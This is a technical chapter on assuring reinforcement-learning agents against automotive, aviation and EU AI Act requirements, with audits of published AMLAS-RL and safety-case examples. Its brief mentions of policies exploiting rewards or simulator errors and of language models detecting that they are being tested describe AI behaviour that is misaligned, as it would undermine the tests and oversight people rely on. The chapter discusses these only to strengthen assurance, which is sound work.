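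The successor, TS 22440, is meant to turn the guidance into requirements. Its third part was a committee draft in April 2026. In June, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, still listed the document as a draft. The slides mention an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI-based tools.

### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, by how well the driver could control it, and by exposure, which is usually the share of operating time the vehicle spends in the relevant situation. The three ratings together determine the event's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which ranges from A to D, the strictest.

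The exposure rating is a problem for agents because a policy's actions determine which situations it gets into. Suppose a hazard arises only when a car follows another very closely, and the other two ratings are at their highest. In records of human driving, cars spend 0.5% of their time that close, so the hazard is rated ASIL B. A policy that has learned to save energy by driving close behind trucks might spend 12% of its time that close, which would raise the rating to ASIL D. Engineers therefore have to measure exposure while the policy is driving.

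ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when everything works as designed, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, search for hazardous ones that nobody has thought of, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Most failures of a learned policy fall under this standard, since the network computes exactly what its weights specify. The directed searches described earlier fit it well. But after retraining, developers need to retest even the scenarios they had listed as known and harmless.

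ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI. Developers have to manage data throughout its life cycle, argue that the AI meets its safety requirements, and monitor it after release. The document is not limited to one technique, but much of its advice on data is better suited to a pedestrian-recognition network than to a policy trained in a simulator.

UL 4600 requires a safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision and lists the topics the case has to address, but it prescribes few methods. Developers can use it for a reinforcement learning policy as readily as for any other component, though they have to work out what evidence would be sufficient.

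### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must also eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

Suppose the yard robot counted as high-risk and learned every night from that day's crossings. If it began to avoid one gate, it would collect little data there and become less and less likely to return. This is the kind of loop the clause describes. The clause does not cover a frozen policy, even though it also influences its own inputs, as when the forklift drivers learned that the robot always gives way.

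As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. An assessor should therefore check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to a particular system.

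Article 15 applies to aircraft indirectly. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, so EASA has to write matching rules for aviation.

### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation software standards ask engineers to trace each behaviour of a program to a written requirement and then test it. How strict this has to be depends on the development assurance level, which runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, through B and C to D, for minor consequences. (A further level, E, is for failures with no effect on safety.)

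*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that neural networks do not fit this scheme because their intended behaviour comes from training data instead of written requirements, and because no one can tell what an individual weight is for.

EASA asks for learning assurance, which means developers have to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements, work on cases it has not seen and withstand disturbances. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from the data and the training rather than the code.

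Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and testing on the way up. Learning assurance adds another V for the learned part, which makes a W. The system for spotting no-entry signs, discussed earlier, shows the order of work:

1. Engineers derive the learned part's requirements from those of the whole system, such as missing a sign in at most one taxi operation in 5,000.
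2. They describe the conditions in which it will work, collect images that represent them, and divide the images into training, validation and test sets.
3. They train the network and verify it on the test set, which completes the first V.
4. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and check that the conversion has not degraded its behaviour.
5. They combine it with the camera and the warning display and test the complete system.

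The fourth step needs more care for an agent. If rounding on the new computer changes one output in 10,000, a sign detector gives a different answer for one image in 10,000, but about 6% of the yard robot's crossings contain at least one changed action, because each crossing has 600 actions. After that action, the robot may follow a path that nobody tested. Comparing individual outputs is therefore not enough, and the developers have to rerun whole episodes on the final hardware.

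### Aviation's rules and their gap

EASA's 2024 Concept Paper Issue 02 covers AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that can act under a person's supervision (Level 2). EASA describes the paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the paper concentrates on supervised learning that finishes before deployment, and EASA will at first accept learned components only at assurance levels C and D.

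On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* says the framework will extend to reinforcement learning later. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it will not permit learning during operation for now. Developers must train offline and release each update through a controlled, documented change, so only an agent with a frozen policy could qualify.

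The comment period on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet issued its replies and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

The guidance now goes further than the rules. On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). It also adds Level 3, at which the AI acts with little or no human involvement. Comments closed on 12 August, and on 5 December EASA's consultation page still offered only the proposed version.

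*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, describes two changes that matter for agents. Learning assurance now covers the correctness, completeness and representativeness of training scenarios as well as data. If no person monitors a Level 3 system, an independent oversight system must do so, much like the runtime monitors described earlier. The post also describes a new net-benefit provision under which EASA could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

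EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a joint process standard, ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Bezzecchi and colleagues expected publication in mid-2026, but EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development that June, and ELISA gives the end of 2026 as the new date. The first release covers only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. Its process includes dividing data into training, validation and test sets, which an agent trained by interaction does not have in the same form.

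The US regulator, the FAA, is concerned instead that the draft focuses too much on how developers build the model and too little on the finished product. It wants evidence about the product, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how closely its outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data. Developers can show that match for an agent only if somebody knows the right action for each situation, and they often choose reinforcement learning because nobody knows it.

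### What replaces the training data set

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an agent that illustrates the problem. It learned in a simulator called BluebirdDT, where it observed the distances and bearings between aircraft, chose actions, and received rewards for goals such as keeping the aircraft safely apart. Its developers froze the policy for a trial on live traffic data, so the agent satisfies the ban on learning in operation. But nobody collected its training data in advance. The data came from the changing policy interacting with the simulator, and a different reward would have produced different data.

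Most requirements for a data set still have a purpose in such a case. They have to apply to whatever produced the data.

| Requirement for a data set | Equivalent for an agent trained by interaction |
|---|---|
| The data cover the operating conditions | The scenarios cover them, and the agent reached the important states during training |
| The labels are correct | The reward favours the intended behaviour, and searches have looked for ways to exploit it |
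| The measurements are accurate | Paired runs have validated the simulator for the claim |
| The test data are separate | The test uses withheld scenarios and, ideally, a different simulator or the real system |
| Every model has a traceable source | Records identify the simulator version, scenarios, reward, training code, settings and random seed |

A list of training scenarios can look complete even if the agent had very little experience of some of them. Suppose the yard robot trains on 200,000 crossings, of which 10% start at dusk and should pass the blind corner. Early in training, the robot gets stuck before the corner in most of these runs and then learns to wait at the dock whenever the light is low. If it reaches the corner in only 5% of the dusk runs, it has 1,000 attempts there instead of 20,000. The developers can discover this only by recording which states the agent visited.

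Separating testing from training also requires more than new scenarios, because a policy that has learned to exploit a simulator error will still pass withheld scenarios in the same simulator.

According to an EASA conference paper, a software tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This suggests that developers may not have to qualify a simulator used for training if they test the finished policy thoroughly by other means. But when the assessor relies on simulated runs as evidence of safety, those runs have no independent check, and the simulator needs qualification to match the risk.

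### Which techniques carry over

| Technique | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Needs change, as in RL-STPA | The policy has no separate modules to analyse, and it affects how often each hazard can arise |
| Requirements tracing | Needs change | Requirements apply to whole trajectories, and nobody can trace them to individual weights |
| Structural coverage | Fails for the network | One input can run all of its code; the technique still works for the ordinary software around it |
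| Data-set requirements | Need change | They have to apply to the scenarios, reward and simulator |
| Robustness tests | Need change | A disturbance can do harm many steps later, so the test has to run to the end of the episode |
| Statistical testing | Carries over | It treats the system as a sealed unit, with an episode as the usual demand |
| Runtime monitors | Carry over | Engineers can verify the monitor and backup by conventional methods, if the physical assumptions hold |
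| Proven-in-use arguments | Fail after retraining | The record belongs to one policy in one environment |
| Change control | Needs change | A small amount of retraining can alter behaviour anywhere |

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. In conventional software, code that no test has run may hide a fault. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons of a neural network to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage.

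The tiny network from the discussion of formal proof shows how little this means. It makes the robot drive on when

$$4\max(0,\,d-1)-\max(0,\,d)>0$$

where $d$ is the distance to an obstacle in metres. The robot therefore stops at 1.33 metres or less. A test at 3 metres runs the whole calculation, and the robot correctly drives on. If training had produced a weight of 40 instead of 4, the same test would pass with the same coverage, but the robot would not stop until the obstacle was 1.03 metres away.

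mefby describes EASA's substitute for requirements tracing as a "proxy". Developers cannot show which requirement led to a particular output, so they show that the output occurred within the declared operating conditions. An assessor can learn little from this about how often an agent fails, because the yard robot's failure rate more than doubled in winter within the same operational design domain. The assessor can still trace a requirement for the whole crossing, such as the half-metre limit, from the hazard that led to it to the trials and the monitor that support it.

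Statistical testing needs the least adaptation, because the formula does not depend on how the software works inside. As long as the test demands match real use, showing that the probability of failure is below a given limit takes the same number of demands whether the program has 50 lines of code or a billion weights. IEC 61508 includes similar arithmetic in an annex on software that already exists.

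A proven-in-use argument relies on past operation instead of new evidence from development. For the strictest level, ASIL D, ISO 26262 requires an incident rate below one in a billion hours, at 70% confidence. With no incidents, the service record has to be at least

$$\frac{-\ln(0.3)}{10^{-9}}\approx 1.2\text{ billion hours}$$

A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 400 hours a year would take 30 years to collect this. If the developer releases a newly trained policy every three months, each version collects only 10 million hours, less than 1% of the requirement. If the policy is frozen, its driving record can become useful evidence of whether it meets a much weaker limit, as long as the people around it don't change their habits.

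According to mefby, the proposed Issue 03 allows for service experience from shadow operations. This experience has the limits of shadow mode described earlier, because the agent is not in control.

Change control normally lets engineers identify which modules a change affects and repeat only the relevant tests. Retraining usually alters most of the network's weights, so no module is unaffected. Developers can instead compare how the old and new policies behave, as in the earlier shadow-run calculation, and repeat the full assessment if their actions differ too often. They also have to treat a new reward, simulator or set of scenarios as a design change, even if the network's code is identical.

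### Whether existing standards are enough

Some engineers and regulators think existing standards are largely sufficient if the learned part has little influence on safety. The FAA's published plan is to use them except where they are clearly inadequate, and to start with uses of low criticality. ASTM's F3269, described earlier, offers a way to limit the influence of a learned controller with a larger role by letting a verified backup override it.

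Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a successful example of the FAA's approach. Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needed a lot of computing power. The pilot always decides, so the function needed only assurance level D. The company documented the network's operating conditions, training data and test results, and agreed with the FAA on how these would meet existing regulations.

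The example supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to, because although the regulations stayed the same, the company and the FAA had to agree on new kinds of evidence for this one case. The network also replaced an algorithm, so its developers presumably had a reference answer for each input, which developers of a reinforcement learning policy usually lack.

Others consider the existing standards inadequate. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, a special condition for aircraft certification, finds that present specifications do not adequately cover machine learning. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, considers the main aviation software standard insufficient because AI systems get their behaviour from data. Reinforcement learning departs further from these standards' assumptions, and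 Imrie and colleagues had to adapt even an existing method for machine learning before applying it.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position in Halldale's article. It wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, and it considers systems unsuitable for safety-critical work if nobody can follow their decisions. That would rule out most deep reinforcement learning policies, however well they performed in trials.

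The case for applying existing standards to the yard robot is strong because the robot can stop, stopping is usually safe, and engineers can verify a brake that depends only on distance and speed. The policy mainly affects how often the brake acts and how many parcels arrive. The case is weaker when the backup's measured success depends on the policy. In the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, for example, a better driving policy left the emergency brake with harder crashes to prevent.

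An air traffic control agent that instructed pilots directly would have no fallback equivalent to braking, because aircraft cannot stop in the air. A backup that takes over during a conflict has to start from wherever the agent has put the aircraft. If engineers cannot verify that the backup works from those positions, the safety case has to rest on the agent's own behaviour. EASA has only begun to propose guidance on assuring the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents.

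## A worked assurance case for a learned controller

Trials, proofs, simulator checks and monitors each support a different claim about an agent. An assurance case sets out, in a form that others can check, the reasoning for deciding whether together they justify letting the agent run. Complete public examples for reinforcement learning are rare. Imrie and colleagues demonstrate their method on a delivery vehicle that exists only in simulation, but they publish enough numbers for an outsider to audit the case, and several of its steps do not hold.

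### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the yard robot creates a dangerous situation in at most one crossing in 10,000". Evidence is a result that somebody can inspect, such as the record of 30,000 crossings without a dangerous situation. The argument is the set of reasons the evidence supports the claim: the test crossings matched the operational profile, they were independent, and the robot still runs the policy that the assessor tested. If the operational profile changes in winter, the record is still accurate but no longer supports the claim.

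Many safety engineers draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the notation's elements, and the table applies them to the yard robot.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | The robot causes at most one collision in 500,000 crossings |
| Context | Paved yard without ice, at most three forklifts, policy version 14 with its emergency brake |
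| Strategy (how the goal divides) | Consider collisions that start with the policy separately from those that start with the hardware |
| Sub-goal | The policy and brake together allow at most one collision in a million crossings |
| Solution (the evidence) | 30,000 crossings without a dangerous situation; tests in which the brake prevented 99% of collisions |
| Assumption | Forklift drivers behave as they did during the trials |

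The notation builds on work from the 1950s by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. His model also includes the warrant, which is the reason that links the data to the claim, and rebuttals, which are conditions under which the claim would be false. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, recommends separating risk arguments from confidence arguments. A risk argument concerns whatever could cause or prevent the hazard, such as the brake. A confidence argument gives the reasons to trust the evidence, such as the calibration of the sensor that measured the braking distance. Cases that mix the two tend to become long and hard to follow.

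### What AMLAS-RL changes

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage process from the University of York. The original *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives each stage an argument pattern, a reusable outline with blanks for the details of a particular system. Paterson and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS on a network that detects stop signs and leave reinforcement learning to future work. Festor and colleagues had already applied it to the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system. AMLAS-RL, published in July 2025, keeps the six stages but changes some of their contents.

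| Stage | AMLAS | AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which system safety requirements apply to the learned component | The same |
| 2. Requirements | Translate them into measures of the model's output, such as precision | Often little to translate, because the requirements concern whole runs |
| 3. Data | Development, internal test and verification data sets | Training, internal test and verification plans |
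| 4. Learning | Train candidates and choose one with the internal test data | Follow the training and test plans, and record the reward function |
| 5. Verification | A separate team uses data that the developers have not seen | A separate team follows its own plan, including a search for reward hacking |
| 6. Deployment | Test the component in the system and log its output when it fails | Also log the sequence of states that led to the failure |

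Plans replace data sets because an agent's data do not exist until it runs. The developers can still decide in advance which simulator to use, how to place the obstacles and when an episode ends. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers do not see while building the agent.

The sixth stage logs sequences because the action just before a failure may not be the one that caused it. If the yard robot turns into a dead end at step 350 and hits the fence at step 400, an engineer who sees only the log of step 400 would blame the wrong action.

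Imrie and colleagues acknowledge that Stages 3 and 4 overlap, a problem they leave to future work. Developers design the reward in Stage 4, but the reward influences which states the agent visits, and therefore the data that Stage 3 is meant to control.

### The simulated vehicle

The vehicle has to reach a goal in an area with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all placed at random for each mission. It has 48 range sensors and controls the speed of its two wheels. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one at every step.

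In Stage 1, a HAZOP study finds that about 20 steps in unsafe zones, added up over a mission, could seriously harm the cargo. A collision ends the mission, and people then face some risk in retrieving the damaged vehicle. Imrie and colleagues set three requirements:

1. The vehicle reaches the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions.
2. It spends no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones.
3. It collides with the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

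The policy controls the whole vehicle, so Stage 2 leaves these requirements unchanged. It does show the developers that the second and third requirements can conflict with reaching the goal.

The Stage 3 plans include 500 initial training episodes, followed by 1,000 internal trials. The verification team plans 500 trials with random placement and 250 that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also runs the vehicle 5,000 more times to estimate a Markov chain, which it analyses with the model checker PRISM.

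| | Required | Internal trials (1,000) | Random verification (500) | Starts near the obstacle (250) | Markov chain (5,000 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Mean steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in each mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues count the internal trials as a pass and judge that the random trials and the chain agree with that result. The trials that start near the obstacle fail to meet the first two limits, so the researchers advise going back to Stage 3 and revising all three plans.

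The vehicle therefore never reaches Stage 6, though the paper describes what would happen there. The team would check that the cargo arrives intact and might add a safeguard that overrides dangerous actions. It would also look for odd behavior, such as always driving in reverse.

In the internal results, the vehicle neither reached the goal nor hit the obstacle in about 32% of trials, so it must have run out of energy. Successful missions ended with 161 units of energy left on average, which means they took about 89 steps. A vehicle still driving after 250 steps is probably stuck or circling, so a larger battery might not help much.

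### Auditing the success rate

The internal trials do not show that the vehicle meets its first requirement. With 602 successes in 1,000 trials, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is 57.6%. A policy with a true rate of exactly 60% would do at least this well 46% of the time. The developers needed about 626 successes to support the claim at 95% confidence. The 500 random verification trials do not support it either, since their lower bound is about 57%.

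The Markov chain looks like separate confirmation by a formal method, but it adds very little. Each state in the chain includes the remaining energy, which falls by one at every step, so a state can occur only at one particular time in a mission. The team estimates each transition probability from the share of runs that made that transition. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 runs are in state A at some step and the other 4,000 are in state B. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second then move to state C, the chain gives C a probability of

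$$0.2\times0.3+0.8\times0.1=0.14$$

That is the 300 + 400 = 700 runs that went there, divided by 5,000. The same is true at every later step. If the chain keeps the energy at full resolution and starts from the observed mix of starting states, its 60.4% probability of reaching the goal is the share of the 5,000 runs that reached it. Its collision probability and mean time in unsafe zones are also averages over those runs. Agreement between the chain and the trials therefore shows that two samples from the same simulator gave similar results.

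The 5,000 runs are still useful as ordinary trials. Adding them to the other 1,500 random runs gives 6,500 in total, with a success rate of 60.4%, and raises the lower bound to 59.4%, which is still below 60%.

If the true success rate is 60.4%, the developers would need about 93,000 runs to have an 80% chance of proving that it exceeds 60%. A policy that succeeded in 65% of missions would need only about 600. The developers would do better to improve the vehicle than to keep testing one so close to the 60% threshold.

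Going back to an earlier stage also creates a statistical problem, because each new version gets another chance to pass. A policy with a true success rate of 58% has an 11% chance of scoring 60% or more in 1,000 trials. If the developers retrain five times without improving it, the chance that at least one version passes is 43%. The developers will also have learned that the verification team starts missions near the obstacle, so the next verification plan needs some new tests.

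### Auditing the other two requirements

The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones to 20 steps on each mission, but the evidence is a mean of 15.94 steps over all missions. If 80% of missions spent 5 steps there and 20% spent 60, the mean would be 16 and one mission in five would break the limit. A mean of 15.94 is possible even if three-quarters of the missions exceed 20 steps. The training plan records this time for every episode. If the test records do too, counting the missions above 20 steps would show whether the controller meets the requirement.

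This requirement is also worded to allow no exceptions, so a single long mission refutes it and no number of random trials can prove it. Dong and colleagues argue that assurance cases for learned components need claims stated as probabilities. "At most 5% of missions spend more than 20 steps in unsafe zones" would be testable, and 59 consecutive missions within the 20-step limit would support it at 95% confidence.

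The trials that started near the obstacle show that the vehicle fails the 20-step requirement as written. Their mean was 23.48 steps, so at least one mission must have taken more than 20. These trials give much weaker evidence that the vehicle fails the first requirement, to reach the goal in 60% of missions. A policy that succeeded in exactly 60% of missions from these starts would have a 24% chance of scoring 57.6% or less in 250 trials. The first requirement also covers missions in general and does not require 60% success from every kind of starting position. Returning the vehicle to Stage 3 was the right decision, but the random trials already gave enough reason for it.

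The limit on collisions has the best support. With 27 collisions in 500 random trials, the upper bound on the collision rate is 7.4%, well below the 10% limit. For starts near the obstacle, the bound is 11%, so the claim holds for the random mix of missions but not yet for those starts.

This result still depends on the simulator. The AMLAS argument pattern for verification requires evidence that the test platform represents the real one and that any formal model represents the system. Imrie and colleagues assume that their simulator captures the vehicle perfectly, which is reasonable because the vehicle exists only in simulation. They plan a version with a physical robot, for which this assumption would need supporting evidence.

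### Checking the formulas

The printed formulas contain mistakes that a reviewer should catch. The paper assigns code 2 to a collision and code 3 to reaching the goal, but the properties for the model checker require code 2 with a probability of at least 0.6 and code 3 with a probability of at most 0.1. Read literally, these properties require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions and reach the goal in no more than 10%. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the team probably checked the right properties and swapped the codes in print.

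Another property is meant to give the expected time the vehicle spends in unsafe zones before it reaches code 2. Some missions never reach code 2, whichever event it stands for. PRISM normally defines such an expectation as infinite, so the reported value of 17.52 must come from a different property.

The reward formula subtracts a cost, but the costs are negative, so as printed the vehicle would gain 10 points for hitting the obstacle. This is probably also a slip, since successes increased much faster than collisions during training. The 7.56% collision figure cannot be a simple share of 1,000 trials, because that would be 75.6 collisions.

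This does not prove that the runs themselves were wrong, and an assessor could check the public code repository that the researchers cite. But a model checker verifies whatever property it is given, even if that property is wrong. AMLAS calls for a written justification that each formal property matches the intent of the requirement, and writing one here would probably have exposed the swapped codes.

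### A system that keeps adapting

AMLAS-RL suits a frozen policy, because its verification stage tests one finished model. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, propose an argument for a system that continues to learn. It rests on four claims:

- The system's present configuration is safe.
- When it changes its behaviour in response to a reward or penalty, the change introduces no new hazard.
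- If it cannot change safely, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- It is safe in that state.

For a yard robot that learns every night, the last two claims are fairly easy to support, because the robot can usually brake and stand still. The second claim is much harder, since it requires showing that every future update will be harmless, including updates based on data nobody has seen yet. As Bragg and Habli point out, the argument also depends on the system recognising an unsafe change. If a harmful update looks harmless, the robot won't move to its fail-safe state.

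They give no evidence for the four claims and instead list seven open problems. One is how far to restrict learning. Tight limits prevent some dangerous behaviour but may also stop the agent from discovering a safer course of action than any its designers knew. Another is whether the system should update its own safety case as it learns, an idea they call "highly contentious".

For now, a site can treat each update as a new frozen policy and repeat the AMLAS-RL stages from learning onwards. This is practical for monthly updates, but a product updated as often as Cursor's would need nearly all the checks to run automatically.

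### A case for a finished system

*Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) presents a safety case for the Quanser QCar, a scale-model car for teaching and research. Another group had already trained the car's policy to cross a four-way intersection without traffic lights, among up to three other cars. Sivakumar carried out a hazard analysis and applied only Stages 1, 2 and 6 of AMLAS, so the case includes no argument about the policy's training and no independent verification.

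One requirement is that the car avoids collisions at least 96% of the time. The evidence comes from four published scenarios, in which every car passed safely. Even if these had been random trials, four successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%, and supporting 96% would take 74 trials without a collision. The scenarios were also deliberately complex, so they are weak evidence of how often the car would crash in ordinary use.

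The same results support the claims that the requirements are valid, that the policy meets them, and that the car still meets them after deployment, so misleading results would undermine all three.

Sivakumar concludes that AMLAS can also be used for a component that is already finished. The example shows that AMLAS's argument patterns fit such a component. But it omits the three stages that produce most of the evidence, and a component is unlikely to fail requirements written after its results are known. The case is more useful as a public example of the format, which was one of its aims.

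Elsewhere in the thesis, GPT-4 wrote safety cases that human assessors rated moderately or mostly reasonable. Someone can therefore produce a well-organised argument without testing the system, so a reviewer should spend most of their time on the evidence.

SAFE-RL is another framework that helps developers build safety cases for reinforcement learning. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber Physical System* (2025) describes its use in three applications involving small autonomous vehicles.

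### The problem of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, objects that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias. In Hawkins's summary of her objection, the writers start from the conclusion that the system is safe, look for support and tend to ignore contrary evidence. The pressure to ignore it is greatest when they write the case after the design is complete, because problems are then expensive to fix.

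The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, one of which was lost in Afghanistan in 2006. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave called the case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and found that it had missed the main dangers. But he also concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss, so his findings support improving safety cases at least as much as abandoning them.

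In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Chris Hobbs (2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to write. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases but consider this one credible. They also found very little research on whether safety cases improve safety, though they add that the same is true of most safety activities.

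Leveson has also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence because safety cases spread in response to disasters such as the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire, so the industries that use them may have been more dangerous to begin with.

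One remedy is to have someone else do the checking, as AMLAS-RL does with its verification team. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) also calls competent outside reviewers a good defence, but notes that they are usually involved only occasionally, mostly near the end.

The vehicle example shows another limit, which is that separate teams using the same faulty test will reach the same conclusion. The verification team sensibly started missions near the obstacle, but it accepted a success rate of 60.8% in 500 trials for the same bad reason that the developers accepted 60.2% in 1,000. If both teams had agreed beforehand that a pass meant 626 successes in 1,000 trials, the vehicle would have failed its internal tests, regardless of what anyone hoped to find.

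The other remedy is to make objections part of the case. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater, and Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for defeaters in cases for autonomous systems. Hawkins distinguishes a rebuttal, which gives evidence that the claim is false, from an undercutting challenge, which questions whether the evidence supports the claim. The mean of 23.48 steps in unsafe zones rebuts the claim that the vehicle meets its second requirement. The objection that a mean of 15.94 does not show what happened in individual missions undercuts the argument for that claim.

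According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until the team has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. A team can abuse this by listing only objections that are easy to answer, which makes the case look more thoroughly tested than it is. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore asks teams to record each objection's severity, the assumptions behind it and the reasons for including or dismissing it. Reviewers can then check the dismissals, where a biased team is most likely to go wrong.

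The search for objections can suffer from the same bias. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic method, the search may become superficial and depend on who is reviewing. A stronger measure in *Assurance 2.0* is the counter-case, a full assurance case for the opposite conclusion. At the yard, a second assessor would have to argue that the robot creates dangerous situations more often than once in 10,000 crossings. With access to the simulator and the logs, that assessor would probably start with the blind corner at dusk.

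## Assessing language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning

An online shop might let a language-model agent handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the shop's policy, and pays or declines the refund. An assessor can treat each request as one demand and define failures such as paying the wrong amount or revealing another customer's address. The calculations for the yard robot then apply, but some of the evidence is easier to collect and some is much harder.

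### What changes when the agent uses software tools

Trials take far less time. The shop can copy its database, run hundreds of episodes in parallel and restore the copies afterwards, so the 2,995 failure-free episodes that support a limit of one failure in 1,000 might take an afternoon instead of weeks. Another language model can play the customer cheaply, but it may explain its problem more clearly than a real customer would.

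Formal proof covers much less of a language-model agent's behavior, because the agent's state includes the whole conversation and every record its tools can reach, and no verifier can work through all the possibilities. Engineers can still verify the ordinary software between the agent and the database. For example, they can prove that a payment tool rejects any refund above the value of the order, whatever the agent writes. Like the robot's brake, this check limits only one kind of harm, and the agent could still refund the wrong order.

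The mix of tasks is open-ended, so no operational profile can list every kind of request. The Good–Turing estimate uses a log of past requests to approximate how often new kinds will appear. The chance that the next request is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the log, divided by the total number of logged requests. If 1,000 logged requests include 40 kinds that appear only once, about 4% of future requests will be of a kind not in the log. An agent that handles every logged kind perfectly could therefore still fail on up to about 4% of requests.

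The policy also changes often. The provider may replace the model, and the shop may rewrite the instructions or add a tool. Each change produces a new policy, so earlier trials are no longer direct evidence of the agent's reliability. Finally, a language model can detect and respond to signs that it is being tested, which a robot's steering network has no obvious way to do.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

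Benchmarks usually report how often an agent succeeds on a single attempt. Researchers also measure success over repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If attempts are independent and $p_t$ is the success rate on task $t$, pass^k for the whole benchmark is the average of $p_t^k$ over its tasks.

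Two agents with the same benchmark score of 90% can differ greatly on these measures.

| | Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% of tasks always succeed, 10% always fail |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 90% | 90% |
| At least one of eight succeeds | Over 99.99% | 90% |
| All eight succeed | 43% | 90% |
| Two attempts at the same task disagree | 18% | 0% |

For an average success rate of 90%, these are the lowest and highest possible values of pass^8.

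A user of the first agent can never be sure that a particular result will be good. If the shop has it produce the same report every night, there is a 57% chance of at least one bad report in eight nights. If the user can recognise a bad report and discard it, three attempts will produce at least one good report 99.9% of the time. Retrying does not solve the problem for a payment or a deleted file, because a bad first attempt has already caused harm.

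Retrying a failed task doesn't help with the second agent, but its users can learn which tasks not to give it. An assessor can exclude those tasks from the operational design domain, and the agent would then be reliable on the rest. The risk is that the mix of requests changes, since the agent's failure rate triples if the tasks it cannot do grow from 10% to 30% of requests.

An assessor can tell these two agents apart with little testing. If the assessor runs 100 tasks twice each, the first agent will give conflicting results on about 18 of them and the second on none. Estimating pass^k for larger $k$ takes more runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs of a task. Half of all possible sets of five of those runs include the failure, so the estimate of pass^5 is 50%. Calculating $0.9^5$ instead would give 59%, but this method overestimates pass^5 on average.

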